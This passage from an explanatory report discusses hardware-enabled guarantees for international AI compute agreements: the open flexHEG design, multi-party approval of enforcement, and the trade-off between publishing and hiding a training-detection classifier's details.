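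The proposed guarantee processor, flexHEG, has an open design to address this distrust, so rival states could examine its plans instead of relying on NVIDIA's word. Baker and colleagues note that if hardware can also block a GPU, designers could require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Neither the United States nor China could then unilaterally switch off the other's chips. Software updates could also require joint approval, since a device would stop being trustworthy if one side could later change its software. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) treats international trust in the devices as a prerequisite separate from the technology itself.

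Openness makes a training detector easier to evade, because a state that has the classifier can privately test ways to disguise training until one works. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was less accurate on average when their tests included attackers who knew how it worked. Those results are a better guide than its overall accuracy to how it would perform under an agreement between rivals.

Baker and colleagues think the best approach may be to publish some details and keep others confidential. For example, both sides could inspect the sealed device and the program that limits its output, while the verifier kept secret the test that the device runs. If the device can output only "pass" or "fail", a hidden test can leak little information. But if the device reported a failure, the inspected state couldn't check why, and it might suspect the verifier of inventing a violation. An agreement would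 need a way to settle such disputes, perhaps by letting inspectors from a third country examine both the test and the readings.
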